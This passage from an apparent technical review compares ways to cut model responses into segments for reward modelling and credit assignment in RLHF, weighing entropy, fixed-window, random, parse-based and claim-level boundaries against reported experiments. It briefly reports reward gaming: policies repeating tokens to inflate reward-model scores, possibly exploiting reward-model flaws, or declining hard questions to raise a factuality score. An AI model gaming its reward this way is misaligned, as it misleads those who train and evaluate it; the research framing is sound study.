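GPT-4 rated the random-window policy best on relevance, coherence and consistency, while the perplexity rule came first only on fluency. This result counts against the obvious objection to fixed windows, which is that they make arbitrary cuts, such as separating "nurse" from "their young". Random windows are even more arbitrary, since they can cut the same text differently each time.

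The lengths 2, 3, 5 and 10 average 5, so the random rule has the same average segment length as the fixed windows of five but cuts in different places. Comparing the two is the closest the paper comes to a clean test of placement, and moving the cuts did no visible harm. TL;DR summaries are also short enough that the oversized final macro action after 60 tokens should rarely matter.

But both rules are arbitrary. The result shows that macro actions don't need regular spacing, but it can't show whether well-placed cuts would beat badly placed ones when the segment lengths are the same. The parse rule cuts at phrase boundaries, but it also changes the segment lengths, because many phrases have fewer than five tokens. A better control would shuffle the order of the parser's segment lengths within each response, keeping the number and sizes of the segments but no longer matching them to the phrases.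 If the shuffled version did equally well, the objection to arbitrary cuts would be much weaker, at least for macro actions.

### How long should a window be?

Chai and colleagues also varied the length of the fixed window, trying 3, 5 and 10 tokens and an unlimited window that turns the whole response into one macro action. Every setting scored higher than ordinary PPO with the reward model, but the two ways of judging the results disagreed about which was best:

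| Measure | Best window |
|---|---|
| Reward-model score on TL;DR | Unlimited |
| Reward-model score on HH-RLHF | 10 tokens |
| GPT-4 ratings on TL;DR | 5 tokens |

On TL;DR, reward model scores are highest with no internal boundaries, while GPT-4's judgments favor about seven decisions per summary. Chai and colleagues attribute GPT-4's preference to the loss of fine-grained control under an unlimited window, and they recommend windows of 5 or 10 tokens.

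Another explanation is that the unlimited window is better at raising the score without improving the summaries. The policy trains against the reward model, so a high score may partly reflect the reward model's flaws. In the same project, policies trained on WebGPT Comparisons, a question-answering dataset, began repeating tokens, which inflated their scores, and the researchers stopped training early.

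One of the paper's sample summaries fits this explanation. The post is about an overweight ten-year-old cat whose owner also has a younger cat of normal weight. The unlimited-window policy wrote a 74-word sentence that said the second cat was the "same age and weight" as the first and then that its weight was completely normal. The five-token policy got both facts right. One example proves little, but it shows the kind of error GPT-4 could have penalized.

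The GPT-4 ratings do not settle the question, however. When Chai and colleagues compared their judges on TL;DR with the 2-billion-parameter model, the reward model's preferences matched those of human annotators on 76% of comparisons, while GPT-4's matched on 58%. The GPT-4 ratings also come from the small sample. Human judgments of the different window lengths would help, but the paper reports none.

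Reward-model scores and GPT-4 ratings also gave different rankings in another experiment. Averaging the critic's predictions over a macro action gave higher reward-model scores than using only the prediction at its last token, but GPT-4 rated the last-token version best for consistency and fluency. Ranking boundary rules by reward-model score alone is therefore unreliable.

### Fewer decisions may not be the whole explanation

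The RLOO baseline in the appendix complicates the simple version of the argument. This algorithm treats the whole response as one action, as an unlimited window does. It has no learned critic and instead compares each response with others the policy wrote for the same prompt, using four responses per prompt in this experiment. On TL;DR, RLOO scored 0.81, close to ordinary PPO's 0.83. Windows of five tokens scored 1.40, and the unlimited window scored even higher.

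So two methods that both make one decision per response had very different results. The number of decisions can't explain that difference, and the critic is an obvious candidate. Chai and colleagues gave RLOO the same learning rate as PPO, so better tuning might also have narrowed the gap.

Chai and colleagues found that the L2 norm of the advantages (the square root of the sum of their squares) was lower during training with macro actions than with ordinary PPO. The same was true of the Q-values, the estimates of total reward after each action. They take this as a sign of more stable and less noisy updates, and think it probably contributed to the faster training.

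A smaller norm is weak evidence of less noise. A norm computed over macro actions would fall even if each advantage stayed the same size, because there are fewer of them. The norm of 35 equal advantages is √5, or about 2.2, times the norm of seven advantages of that size. Smaller advantages can also carry less information. An estimator that always returned zero would have the smallest possible norm, but the policy would learn nothing from it. Showing that the noise fell would require measuring how much the estimates vary across repeated samples from the same policy.

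Training with macro actions was also unstable for the 7-billion-parameter model on TL;DR at a KL penalty weight of 0.05, so Chai and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.01. If ordinary PPO kept the larger weight, the looser penalty may account for some of the macro-action policy's lead at that size, 2.47 to 1.90. But the advantage doesn't seem limited to Gemma. On Llama-3.2-3B, five-token windows raised the reward-model score from 3.33 to 3.96, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries in 61% of comparisons and ordinary PPO's in 34%.

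### Windows for the reward model itself

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a preference reward model on fixed windows, although a search can miss one. Yin and colleagues cut responses by entropy, and their main experiment compares those segments with whole responses, sentences and tokens, but not with fixed windows.

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists equal-length chunks as one way to divide a response for segment rewards, but objects that the boundaries may not fit the content. Its formula gives the reward model both the full response and the segment to be scored. Like Wu and colleagues' encoder, such a model could see the "kg" after a cut at "2.", so arbitrary cuts should harm it less.

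Some related methods use token windows. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides a reasoning trace into steps of roughly equal token count. A step earns a reward if it raises the policy's log-probability of the correct answer above the highest level reached by any earlier step. This requires a known answer but not a trained reward model. The paper describes the steps as semantically coherent, though splitting by token count alone doesn't ensure that.

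*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) comes closer because it trains a model to score partial answers. The scores guide a search among candidate blocks of text while the language model is answering, and engineers tune the block size on a validation set. The paper argues that scoring every token would take more computation and might work less well, since an imperfect scorer's errors could compound. This is a reason to score less often, whether the text is cut into windows or sentences.

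Guo and colleagues give each segment about the same number of low-probability tokens, rather than the same total number of tokens. Gong and colleagues also cut by token probability, and argue that a good advantage signal depends on well-chosen boundaries at shifts in meaning. If they are right, fixed windows should give a poorer signal. But they work on tasks with checkable answers and don't train a segment-level reward model, so their argument, like Chai's results, applies to reward models only by analogy.

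## The view that boundaries belong where the model is uncertain

Some tokens are much easier to predict than others. After "Wh" in an answer about whales, "ales" is almost certain, but after "Whales are mammals. They" dozens of verbs are possible. Yin and colleagues base their boundary rule on the assumption that the tokens inside a meaningful unit are predictable from what precedes them, while the first token of a new unit is not. If that is right, a program can find the units by looking for places where the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. This method needs no punctuation rules or parser, and unlike fixed windows, its segments can vary in length with the text.

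### Where the premise comes from

The rule goes back to *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used it without reinforcement learning. The method leaves the language model unchanged and uses a reward model to steer it as it writes. Each segment ends when the entropy of the language model's next-token prediction reaches a threshold or the segment reaches a length limit, such as 32 tokens. An ordinary response-level reward model then scores everything written so far, and the program either keeps the new segment or generates a replacement. The higher the score, the more likely it is to keep the segment.

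Li and colleagues needed good stopping points because response-level reward models are trained on complete responses and may score fragments inaccurately. They argue that a score is reliable if the text stops at the end of a "semantic piece". On HH-RLHF, their partial-response scores came closer to the accuracy of full-response scores than those of two rival methods. But the rivals also computed their scores differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the cuts.

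In a more direct comparison, Li and colleagues ended segments at full stops instead. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers 7.80 out of 10, against 7.66 with entropy cuts, and Claude 3 rated them 8.19, against 8.12. There is no sign here that entropy cuts produced better answers, although the full-stop version needed 55% more calls to the language model.

Their batching experiment accidentally tests placement. To write several responses at once, the program averages their entropies and cuts them all at the same moment, so each response's cuts partly depend on the others. The average reward-model score fell from 12.17 for single responses to 10.78 for batches of two and 9.74 for batches of four. GPT-4's ratings also fell, to 7.41 and 7.48. This is mild evidence that placement matters, but the segments probably also get longer, because averaging flattens the peaks and fewer of them reach the threshold.

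Both Li and Yin cite *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) for the premise itself. That paper compares two ways of reading a chat model's answer to a multiple-choice question, either by the option letter with the highest first-token probability or by the text the model goes on to write. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two disagreed on more than 60% of survey questions. This is a useful warning about evaluation, but the paper does not compare entropy at the start of a phrase with entropy inside one.

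The premise is plausible, but the citation doesn't support it. Researchers could test it with little compute by running an SFT model once over text with known sentence and phrase boundaries and checking whether entropy is higher just after the boundaries than elsewhere.

### How entropy becomes a boundary

For each position i in a response y, Yin and colleagues compute the entropy of the SFT model's prediction:

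Hᵢ = −Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) · log p(v | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p is the probability that the SFT model gives v after the prompt x and the preceding tokens. If Hᵢ is above the entropy cutoff, token i starts a new segment.

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and log k when k tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the main cutoff of 1.75 corresponds roughly to the uncertainty of an even choice among six tokens. Yin and colleagues also set the cutoff to 1,000, which entropy never reaches, to keep the response whole, and to 0 to make every token its own segment.

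The formula uses only the prediction, so the actual next token doesn't affect whether there is a cut before it. Suppose the SFT model gives "tonnes" a probability of 97% after "weigh about 2.5", and the response continues with "kg". Entropy is low there, so the rule makes no cut, although this is where the answer goes wrong. Chai and colleagues' perplexity rule uses the probability of the actual token, so it would probably cut there.

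The full method has four steps:

1. Before reward training, the SFT model processes both responses in every preference pair, and the program records the cuts. The SFT model is frozen, so this happens only once.
2. The reward model learns to score each segment, and the average of the segment scores goes into the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. During PPO, the policy writes a response and the same frozen SFT model cuts it, using the same cutoff. The reward model then scores the segments.
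4. The program normalizes each score according to the segment's position in the response, divides it evenly among the segment's tokens and passes the result to PPO.

The cuts in the third step should take little extra compute, as with the perplexity rule. Using the same cutting model in both stages also lets the reward model score the kind of segment it was trained on. This seems to matter, since training with a response-level reward model applied to entropy segments made the policy worse than it was before training.

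Yin and colleagues chose to average the segment rewards after looking at their preference data. In one pair, the preferred answer about the longest-lived trees names bristlecone pines and gives their age, while the rejected answer is vague and discusses climate and soil. They concluded that preferred responses have better segments on average. PPO, however, maximizes the sum of the normalized segment rewards, so the number of segments can affect the total.

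### The whale answer at two cutoffs

The entropies below are invented to show how the rule works. No model produced them.

```
Wh (2.4) | ales (0.1) | are (1.2) | mammals (1.6) | . (1.3) |
They (1.9) | breathe (2.6) | air (0.4) | , (1.4) |
nurse (2.5) | their (0.5) | young (0.6) | , (0.9) | and (1.1) |
weigh (2.4) | about (1.5) | 2 (2.0) | . (1.2) | 5 (1.9) | kg (0.7) |
at (1.0) | birth (0.2) | . (0.3)
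```

These are the segments at cutoffs of 1.75 and 2.25:

```
Cutoff 1.75:
[Whales are mammals.] [They] [breathe air,] [nurse their young, and]
[weigh about] [2.] [5 kg at birth.]

Cutoff 2.25:
[Whales are mammals. They] [breathe air,] [nurse their young, and]
[weigh about 2.5 kg at birth.]
```

The higher cutoff correctly gives the false claim its own segment, but it groups "They" with the wrong sentence and leaves "and" at the end of a claim it doesn't belong to. Both errors occur because small words like these are often easy to predict, so uncertainty peaks at the verb that follows them.

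At the lower cutoff, the model is uncertain enough about the digits to cause cuts, so "2.5" splits in two, as it did under the full-stop rule. "They" is now a segment by itself and counts as much in the average as the whole claim about nursing.

Raising the cutoff can only remove cuts, so every boundary at 2.25 is also a boundary at 1.75. Real entropies would probably give fewer segments than these. Yin and colleagues' segments averaged roughly ten tokens at the lower end of their preferred cutoff range, and segments of that length would divide this 23-token answer into two or three pieces.

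### How the trained policies compared

Yin and colleagues trained their reward models on about 700,000 preference pairs from a mixture of public datasets, then ran PPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. Their main experiment used Phi3-mini Instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. They used GPT-4o to judge the resulting policies' answers against answers from versions of GPT-4.

| Unit that receives the reward | AlpacaEval 2.0: length-controlled win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0: raw win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0: average length in characters | Arena-Hard: win rate | Arena-Hard: average length in tokens |
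|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 18.9% | 14.4% | 1,473 | 25.1% | 490 |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 29.1% | 2,164 | 31.3% | 623 |
| "Sentence" | 25.6% | 32.9% | 2,626 | 32.8% | 671 |
| Token | 27.8% | 26.5% | 1,940 | 27.2% | 533 |
| Entropy segment | 31.1% | 34.5% | 2,257 | 34.0% | 593 |

Entropy segments had the highest win rate in every column. They led whole responses by 4 points on the length-controlled measure, with answers only 4% longer, so length alone doesn't explain the lead. Chance typically moves a win rate near 30% by about 1.6 points on this benchmark, so the lead is suggestive but not conclusive.

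The comparison with "sentences" is harder to interpret. Entropy segments led by 5.5 points on the length-controlled measure but by only 1.6 on raw win rate and 1.2 on Arena-Hard, and the two smaller gaps could easily be chance. The length-controlled gap is larger mostly because the "sentence" policy wrote answers 16% longer without doing any better.

The quotation marks are there because the baseline cuts at commas, colons, semicolons and line breaks as well as at the ends of sentences, so its segments are closer to clauses. Yin and colleagues call this the "coarser" option and conclude that sentences are too long to help much. Their experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because they never tested whole sentences. It is better read as a comparison between entropy and punctuation as ways to place boundaries. The two kinds of segment may even have had similar lengths, but the paper doesn't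 report the length of the "sentences".

Normalization is another possible explanation. Without it, the entropy-segment policy's length-controlled win rate fell to 19.6%, a bigger change than any difference between boundary rules in the table. The paper says the baselines were tuned for a fair comparison, but doesn't say whether the "sentence" policy received the same position-dependent normalization.

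Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment, without the "sentence" baseline, on two models that had been through supervised fine-tuning only:

| Starting model | Unit that receives the reward | AlpacaEval 2.0: length-controlled win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0: average length in characters | Arena-Hard: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3.1-mini | Whole response | 19.4% | 1,542 | 19.5% |
| Phi3.1-mini | Token | 22.5% | 1,687 | 23.2% |
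| Phi3.1-mini | Entropy segment | 26.2% | 1,795 | 28.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Whole response | 21.2% | 2,218 | 18.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Token | 23.8% | 1,744 | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Entropy segment | 25.1% | 2,264 | 30.4% |

Entropy segments again did best on both models. On Llama-3-8B, their length-controlled lead over tokens is only 1.3 points, but their Arena-Hard lead is 4.4 points with answers of almost the same length. The consistency across three models is better evidence than any single gap. It supports segments of intermediate length over both extremes, but it does not show that entropy finds the best places to cut.

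On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, entropy segments had no such advantage. The Phi3-mini policy trained with whole-response rewards scored 77.8%, compared with 84.1% for "sentences", 86.7% for entropy segments and 87.3% for tokens. All three finer divisions beat whole-response rewards, even though the PPO prompts came from a general chat dataset.

### What the cutoff test measures

Yin and colleagues also tried cutoffs of 1.5, 1.75, 2.0 and 2.25 on Phi3-mini. The policy trained at 1.5 was clearly weaker than the other three. They attribute this to the low cutoff splitting the text into pieces that are less complete in meaning.

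But changing the cutoff also changes the length of the segments, and length alone could explain the result. Shuffling the order of the segment lengths, the control suggested earlier for parse-tree cuts, would separate the effect of length from the effect of where the cuts fall. If shuffled segments did as well, the entropies would be helping only by setting a good average length. The paper's preprint has no such control, and its other baselines don't separate the two effects either.

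The paper's reported word counts also seem too low. It equates average segments of 10 to 22 tokens with "about 3 to 7 words", but by the common rule of thumb of four tokens to three words, they would be roughly 7 to 17 words. The difference matters to anyone copying the method, because a 17-word segment is often a whole sentence rather than a phrase. The token counts are probably more reliable, since the segmentation program works in tokens. The word counts are worth checking against the released code and the version Yin and colleagues later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

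Li and colleagues recommend adjusting the entropy threshold until each response has 5 to 10 segments. For responses at Li's 128-token limit, that is about 13 to 26 tokens per segment, close to Yin's range. Li used thresholds of 3.0 for one model and 2.0 for another, while Yin used 1.75 for the Phi models and 2.0 for Llama. The threshold evidently needs to be reset for each model, and average segment length is a more useful target than the entropy value.

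### Uncertainty without a new unit

Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which can be high even when the meaning is settled. For example, "The reviews were" might be followed by "good", "great", "strong", "positive", "glowing" or "excellent". If these six words are equally likely, the entropy is about 1.79, above the 1.75 threshold for a cut, yet they all mean much the same thing and none of them starts a new thought. Similarly, hundreds of names could follow "a girl named" in a story, so the rule would separate the name from the phrase that introduces it.

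The rule could also make the opposite error and miss a boundary where the next token is easy to predict. After a paragraph that begins "On the one hand", the next paragraph's "On" may be predictable, and so may the "3." after the second item of a numbered list, though both start new units.

Evidence from math and code suggests that this problem occurs in practice. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides solutions into steps wherever the model gave a low probability to the token it wrote. The cuts tended to come inside mathematical expressions, at the choice of a noun and at the final answer. Probability was particularly high at line breaks, where people normally expect a step to end. This only partly undermines the premise, since a line break can be predictable while the first word after it is not. But a cut in the middle of an equation is hard to describe as the start of a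 semantic unit.

Liu and colleagues don't see these cuts as mistakes, because they want boundaries at decisions. They argue that many reasoning errors come from a wrong calculation or a wrong word. This suggests a better argument for entropy cuts than the one about meaning. If the first token of a segment is a real choice and the rest more or less follow from it, giving them all the same reward loses little information, since the reward mainly has to reflect whether the choice was good. On this view, cutting before "2.5" makes sense because the number is the decision that makes the whale answer false.

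However, a model can make a mistake without being uncertain. If the SFT model has learned a false fact well, its entropy stays low, so the false claim shares a segment with the text before it.

### Related methods and their signals

AdaptiveStep uses the probability of the sampled token, not entropy, and cuts at the 2% of tokens where it is lowest, which gives steps of about 50 tokens on average. Liu and colleagues take the 2% from a claim about how much of human thinking is deep thinking, which has no obvious bearing on tokens. Their formal definition puts the uncertain token at the end of a step, whereas Yin and colleagues put it at the start of the next one. In the whale answer, the step would therefore end with the "2", so the step's score could reflect that choice.

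AdaptiveStep then trains a process reward model on labels from sampled continuations rather than human preferences. The language model writes eight continuations from each cut, and the step gets a label of 1 if any of them reaches the right answer. When the reward model was used to choose among candidate tokens during generation, one language model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 25.0% to 28.6%. With two earlier process reward models, it reached 27.6% and 27.8%. The test favors AdaptiveStep because the reward model is called at low-probability tokens, where AdaptiveStep's model had learned to give scores. The reward models also differed in training data and base model, so the gap can't be attributed to the boundary rule alone.

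According to *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026), EDU-PRM, a process reward model from 2025, uses high entropy to choose where a tree search should branch into alternative solutions. Branching helps wherever the model could plausibly continue in two ways, whether or not a new segment starts there. Good results from such a search would therefore be weak evidence that high entropy marks the boundaries of meaningful segments.

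*Believe Your Model* (2026) uses high-entropy tokens to decide when to check a model's confidence during reasoning. Using these tokens alone made the steps far too short, so it also set a minimum step length of 200. It describes paragraph breaks as more appropriate for reasoning tasks because they keep each paragraph's logic together.

| Method | Signal | Where it cuts | Length rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
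| Li and colleagues | Entropy | At or above 2.0 or 3.0, depending on the model | At most 32 tokens, for example | Choosing text during generation |
| Yin and colleagues | Entropy | Above 1.75 or 2.0, depending on the model | None | Preference reward model and PPO |
| Liu and colleagues | Probability of the sampled token | Lowest 2% of tokens | None | Process reward model |
| Ding and colleagues | Entropy | Up to five highest peaks | At least 10 tokens apart | Reinforcement learning with a process reward model |
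| *Believe Your Model* | Entropy | Above 0.672 | Minimum of 200 | Confidence checks during generation |

Three of the five methods add a length rule to the uncertainty signal. Entropy peaks can cluster, as they do at "They" and "breathe" in the invented example. A preference reward model would probably also benefit from a minimum segment length.

### Whose entropy, and does it drift?

Yin and colleagues use the frozen SFT model throughout, so a given response always gets the same cuts. This is the cautious choice, but segment lengths can still change during training. As the policy changes, it writes different text, and the SFT model may be more or less certain about that text than about its own. Plotting the average segment length during PPO would show whether this happens.

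The alternative is to use the policy's own entropy. The boundaries would then mark the choices the policy currently faces, which fits the argument about decisions. But they would move as training proceeds, and the reward model would have to score segments unlike those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning can also make a policy's predictions more concentrated. A fixed entropy cutoff would then produce fewer and fewer cuts, until the segment-level reward was almost a response-level one.

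Ding and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that the peaks grow stronger. They rely on an earlier study, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025). By their account, it found that high-entropy tokens generally gain entropy during training while other tokens stay about the same, and that peaks often fall on connecting words such as "however" and "wait". The second finding gives some support to the original premise, at least in reasoning text, where such words often begin a new step.

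The reply works better for their own method than for others. Because they cut at the highest peaks instead of applying a cutoff, a general fall in entropy wouldn't reduce the number of cuts as long as the ranking stayed the same. A taller peak is easier to find, but it isn't necessarily a more meaningful boundary. The evidence comes from training on reasoning problems, so it's unclear whether entropy behaves the same way when a policy learns from human preferences about chat responses.

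### Entropy cuts against random cuts

PRPO also includes the control that Yin and colleagues' experiments lack, although in a different setting. It trains a policy on math problems without using a value function. It cuts each solution at up to five entropy peaks, and an existing process reward model scores every segment. Each token's advantage is its segment's normalized score plus a term that is higher if the whole solution did better than others to the same problem.

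With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PRPO solved 64.4% of the problems in a MATH test set, compared with 61.2% for GRPO, a similar algorithm that uses only the final result. When Ding and colleagues changed only the cuts, PRPO's accuracy fell to 29.8% with six equal parts and to 2.4% with five random cuts at least ten tokens apart.

These differences are very large. Before this training, the same model solved 49.8% of the problems when given four worked examples, so training with equal or random cuts apparently made it much worse, rather than just helping less than entropy cuts did.

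Ding and colleagues suggest that arbitrary segments mix correct and incorrect reasoning, so some tokens inevitably get the wrong reward. That is probably true, but it can't be the full explanation. Entropy cuts also leave at most six segments in a solution that may run to hundreds of tokens, so those segments must often be mixed too. Mixing also doesn't explain why random cuts did so much worse than equal parts, since both ignore the content.

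Unstable training is probably part of the answer. When Ding and colleagues kept the entropy cuts but normalized the process rewards within each group of solutions, accuracy reached 64.0% and then dropped to almost zero after the sixth epoch. So the method can collapse with entropy cuts too, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how often each version collapses. The numbers of segments also weren't perfectly matched, because the published algorithm takes the five highest peaks and then discards any that are too close together, which can leave fewer than five cuts.

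Another possibility is that the process reward model gives low scores when the text stops in a strange place, such as halfway through an expression. Every token in the segment would then have a negative advantage. Ding and colleagues themselves argue that negative advantages early in a response push a policy toward short, meaningless outputs. Comparing the reward model's average score at entropy, equal and random cuts would test this.

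If that explanation is right, it would reconcile these results with Chai and colleagues' finding that random cuts did no visible harm. Their reward model scored only complete summaries, whereas PRPO's scores a fragment at every cut. Where the cuts fall could then matter much more for reward segments than for macro actions, even if entropy peaks are only one of several safe places to cut.

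## The view that boundaries should follow meaning or function

Yin and colleagues cut responses at entropy peaks because they want each segment to be complete in meaning. But entropy is only an indirect sign of that, and another view is that a program should identify units of meaning directly. On this view, a segment should be whatever can be right or wrong by itself, whether it is three words or half a page.

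This view treats a reward as a judgment of quality, which a policy can learn from only if it is clear which text is being judged. "Nurse their young" can earn a reward for being true, but the lone "They" that the entropy rule produced at its lower cutoff contains nothing to judge. Boundaries based on full stops or entropy may not fall where a new claim, step or action starts, because full stops depend on grammar and entropy depends on predictability.

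The weak point is the phrase "by itself". Advice to take amoxicillin may be good only under the condition stated before it, and a line in a proof depends on the lines above. Someone therefore has to decide how much context belongs in the unit, and there are at least five candidates:

| Unit | Example | How a program finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic constituent (a phrase in a grammar tree) | "their young" | Grammar parser |
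| Elementary discourse unit (usually a clause) | "because they nurse their young" | Discourse parser |
| Atomic claim | Whales breathe air | Language model that rewrites the text as separate statements |
| Paragraph or reasoning step | One stage of a geometry solution | Blank lines, or a shift in meaning between neighboring sentences |
| Functional part | A database lookup, or the answer based on it | Markers in the record of the conversation |

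### Phrases, and how SCAR divides a reward

Constituents are nested, so a parse contains many possible segments, and choosing among them requires a second rule, such as Chai and colleagues' limit of about five tokens. Parsers also need a grammar for each language. A more basic problem is that many phrases fail this view's own test. "About 2.5 kg" is a proper constituent, but it is neither true nor false until we know what weighs that much.

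*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses constituents to divide the score of an ordinary response-level reward model. It does this with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players according to what each contributes. Here the players are pieces of text. The method blanks out some pieces and runs the reward model on the rest. A piece's share is the average change in the score when that piece is added, over every order in which the pieces could be added.

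Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to the first whale sentence alone, −0.6 to the second alone, 0.2 to both together and 0 to neither. The shares are:

First sentence: ½ [ (1.0 − 0) + (0.2 − (−0.6)) ] = 0.9

Second sentence: ½ [ (−0.6 − 0) + (0.2 − 1.0) ] = −0.7

The shares add up to 0.2, the score of the full response. Difference rewards would be 1.0 and −0.8, because they are computed only for the order in which the sentences were written. SCAR places each share on the last token of its piece. Cao and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is the same as with one final reward, because the total doesn't change. The choice of boundaries can therefore change how well and how quickly a policy learns, but not which policy is optimal.

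The calculation requires scoring 2ⁿ combinations for n pieces, which is 16 for four pieces and about 8.4 million for the 23 tokens of the whale answer. SCAR uses an approximation whose compute grows with n², and it uses larger pieces for longer responses, moving from tokens to constituents to sentences. The reward model also has to score text with pieces missing, though it was not trained on such text. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit every reward model.

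On TL;DR, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those of ordinary RLHF in 61.2% of comparisons. On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's responses in 56.3% of comparisons. These results support dividing the reward, but they don't favor any particular boundary.

The paper's one boundary test compared constituents with single tokens on TL;DR. The reward-model scores were similar, but 1,000 training steps took 7 GPU hours with constituents and 48 with tokens. Each version had only one run because the token version was too slow to repeat. Constituents clearly need less compute than tokens, but the reduction may have nothing to do with grammar, since five-token windows would also have reduced the number of pieces.

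### Clauses linked by discourse relations

Discourse units come closer to what this view requires. In Rhetorical Structure Theory, a framework from linguistics, a text is a tree whose smallest parts are elementary discourse units. These are usually clauses, according to *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story* (2024). Labels on the tree show how the parts relate, for example as a consequence or an elaboration. *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models* (2020) explains that related pairs often have a central part, the "nucleus", and a part less essential to the writer's purpose, the "satellite".

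The labels could help with the amoxicillin sentence from earlier:

```
[If the patient has no allergy to penicillin,]    satellite (condition)
[amoxicillin is a reasonable choice.]             nucleus
```

A comma rule would cut in the same place but wouldn't record that the second clause depends on the first. A reward model given that dependency could score the advice together with its condition, or give the nucleus more weight in the total.

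This approach requires another trained model to process every response the policy generates. If that model links a warning to the wrong piece of advice, the reward will be wrong even if all the cuts are in sensible places. Tables and program code don't consist of clauses, so they would need a separate rule.

### Atomic claims are not segments

Atomic claims fit the view best, since each one is true or false by definition. The whale answer contains four:

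| Claim | Words that express it in the response | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Whales are mammals | "Whales are mammals" | True |
| Whales breathe air | "They breathe air" | True |
| Whales nurse their young | "They … nurse their young" | True |
| Whales weigh about 2.5 kg at birth | "They … weigh about 2.5 kg at birth" | False |

No set of cuts can produce these four claims, because the last two are not continuous stretches of text and three of the claims share the word "They".

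*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to reward individual claims. The policy writes an answer, splits it into sentences and lists the factual statements in each one. It then checks each statement against retrieved reference documents and rates how informative it is. To place the truth reward, a program finds the longest sequence of text, allowing gaps, that the statement shares with its sentence, and assigns the reward to the last matching token.

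In the whale answer, the four rewards would go on "mammals", "air", "young" and "birth". If a true claim earns 1 and a false one −1, the reward-to-go is −1 throughout "weigh about 2.5 kg at birth" but +1 at "They", because two true claims also come after it. The false claim still lowers the reward-to-go of every token before it, so "nurse their young" gets 0 instead of 1. A single reward of −1 for the whole sentence would be harsher, giving every token in it −1.

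The method fails when two claims end on the same word. "Whales and sharks breathe air" contains one true claim and one false one, and both rewards would fall on "air" and cancel. Text without a factual claim, such as a useful question, gets no truth reward. Extraction and checking also take several rounds of generation for each response, and the policy may miss its own errors.

For a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of claims that an automatic checker judged correct, averaged over three question sets, rose from 63.9% to 68.6%. Two fine-tuning methods that used feedback on whole responses reached 64.5% and 65.3%. But those methods also learned from a fixed set of answers rather than from the policy's latest ones, so the unit of reward may not explain the difference. When Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, it went from answering 73% of biography questions to answering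 59%, so it may have improved its score partly by declining difficult questions.

### Paragraphs and reasoning steps

Paragraphs are much easier to find because models usually put a blank line between them. A paragraph in a math solution often contains one complete step, but a model can also put three steps in one paragraph or split one calculation across several. A policy could learn to change its formatting if that brought more reward.

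If a response has no blank lines, a program can convert each sentence to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cut where neighboring embeddings differ sharply. This method needs only a small extra model, but it detects changes in topic, not correctness. A true sentence about the weight of newborn whales and a false one next to it would probably have similar embeddings and end up in the same segment.

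Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Visual Representation and Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, used paragraphs as the segments for a model that solves math problems with diagrams. They start from GRPO, which compares several answers to the same problem and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Their method, KAWHI, multiplies this advantage by a weight for each paragraph. A paragraph gets a larger weight when the model's internal states for it align more closely with the important parts of the image.

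They argue that cutting by sentence or token breaks up coherent reasoning, "amplifying noise and destabilizing credit signals". Their experiment measured only the accuracy of the final answers:

| Unit that receives a weight | MathVerse | MathVision |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 45.94% | 28.29% |
| Paragraph | 47.56% | 29.28% |
| Sentence | 47.11% | 26.64% |
| Token | 46.21% | 26.64% |

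Paragraphs did best on both benchmarks, but this is weak evidence about noise. Testing the claim about noise would require measuring how much the updates vary between samples or how much the results vary between runs, and the paper compares the methods on only one model and reports no spread. The gaps are also small. Most of the paper's MathVision percentages are exact multiples of 1/304, which suggests that the test had 304 questions. If so, paragraphs beat sentences by eight questions and ordinary GRPO by three.

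The weighting formula is another possible explanation. Before scaling, the weights in a response add up to 1, so each of M segments gets 1/M on average. The program then scales them to a range from w_min to w_max, which makes the average weight:

w_min + (w_max − w_min) / M

A solution might divide into 6 paragraphs or 300 tokens, so cutting by token brings the average weight close to the minimum. Finer cuts therefore shrink the advantages as well as redistributing them. A fairer comparison would rescale the weights to have the same average for every type of unit.

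### Tool calls and final answers

Some responses have parts with different jobs. To look up an order, for example, an assistant writes a tool call, a structured request to another program, and then uses the result to answer the customer. Either part can be good when the other is bad. *SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that requests an order's history when it should have requested the order's status. The history happens to include the delivery time, so the final answer is still correct.

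Ordinary GRPO adds the scores for the tool call and the final answer. Suppose the tool call scores 0.2 below the average for its group of responses and the final answer scores 0.5 above. The total is 0.3 above average, so training reinforces every token, including those in the below-average tool call. SLCA-GRPO normalizes the two scores separately and applies each one only to its own part of the response.

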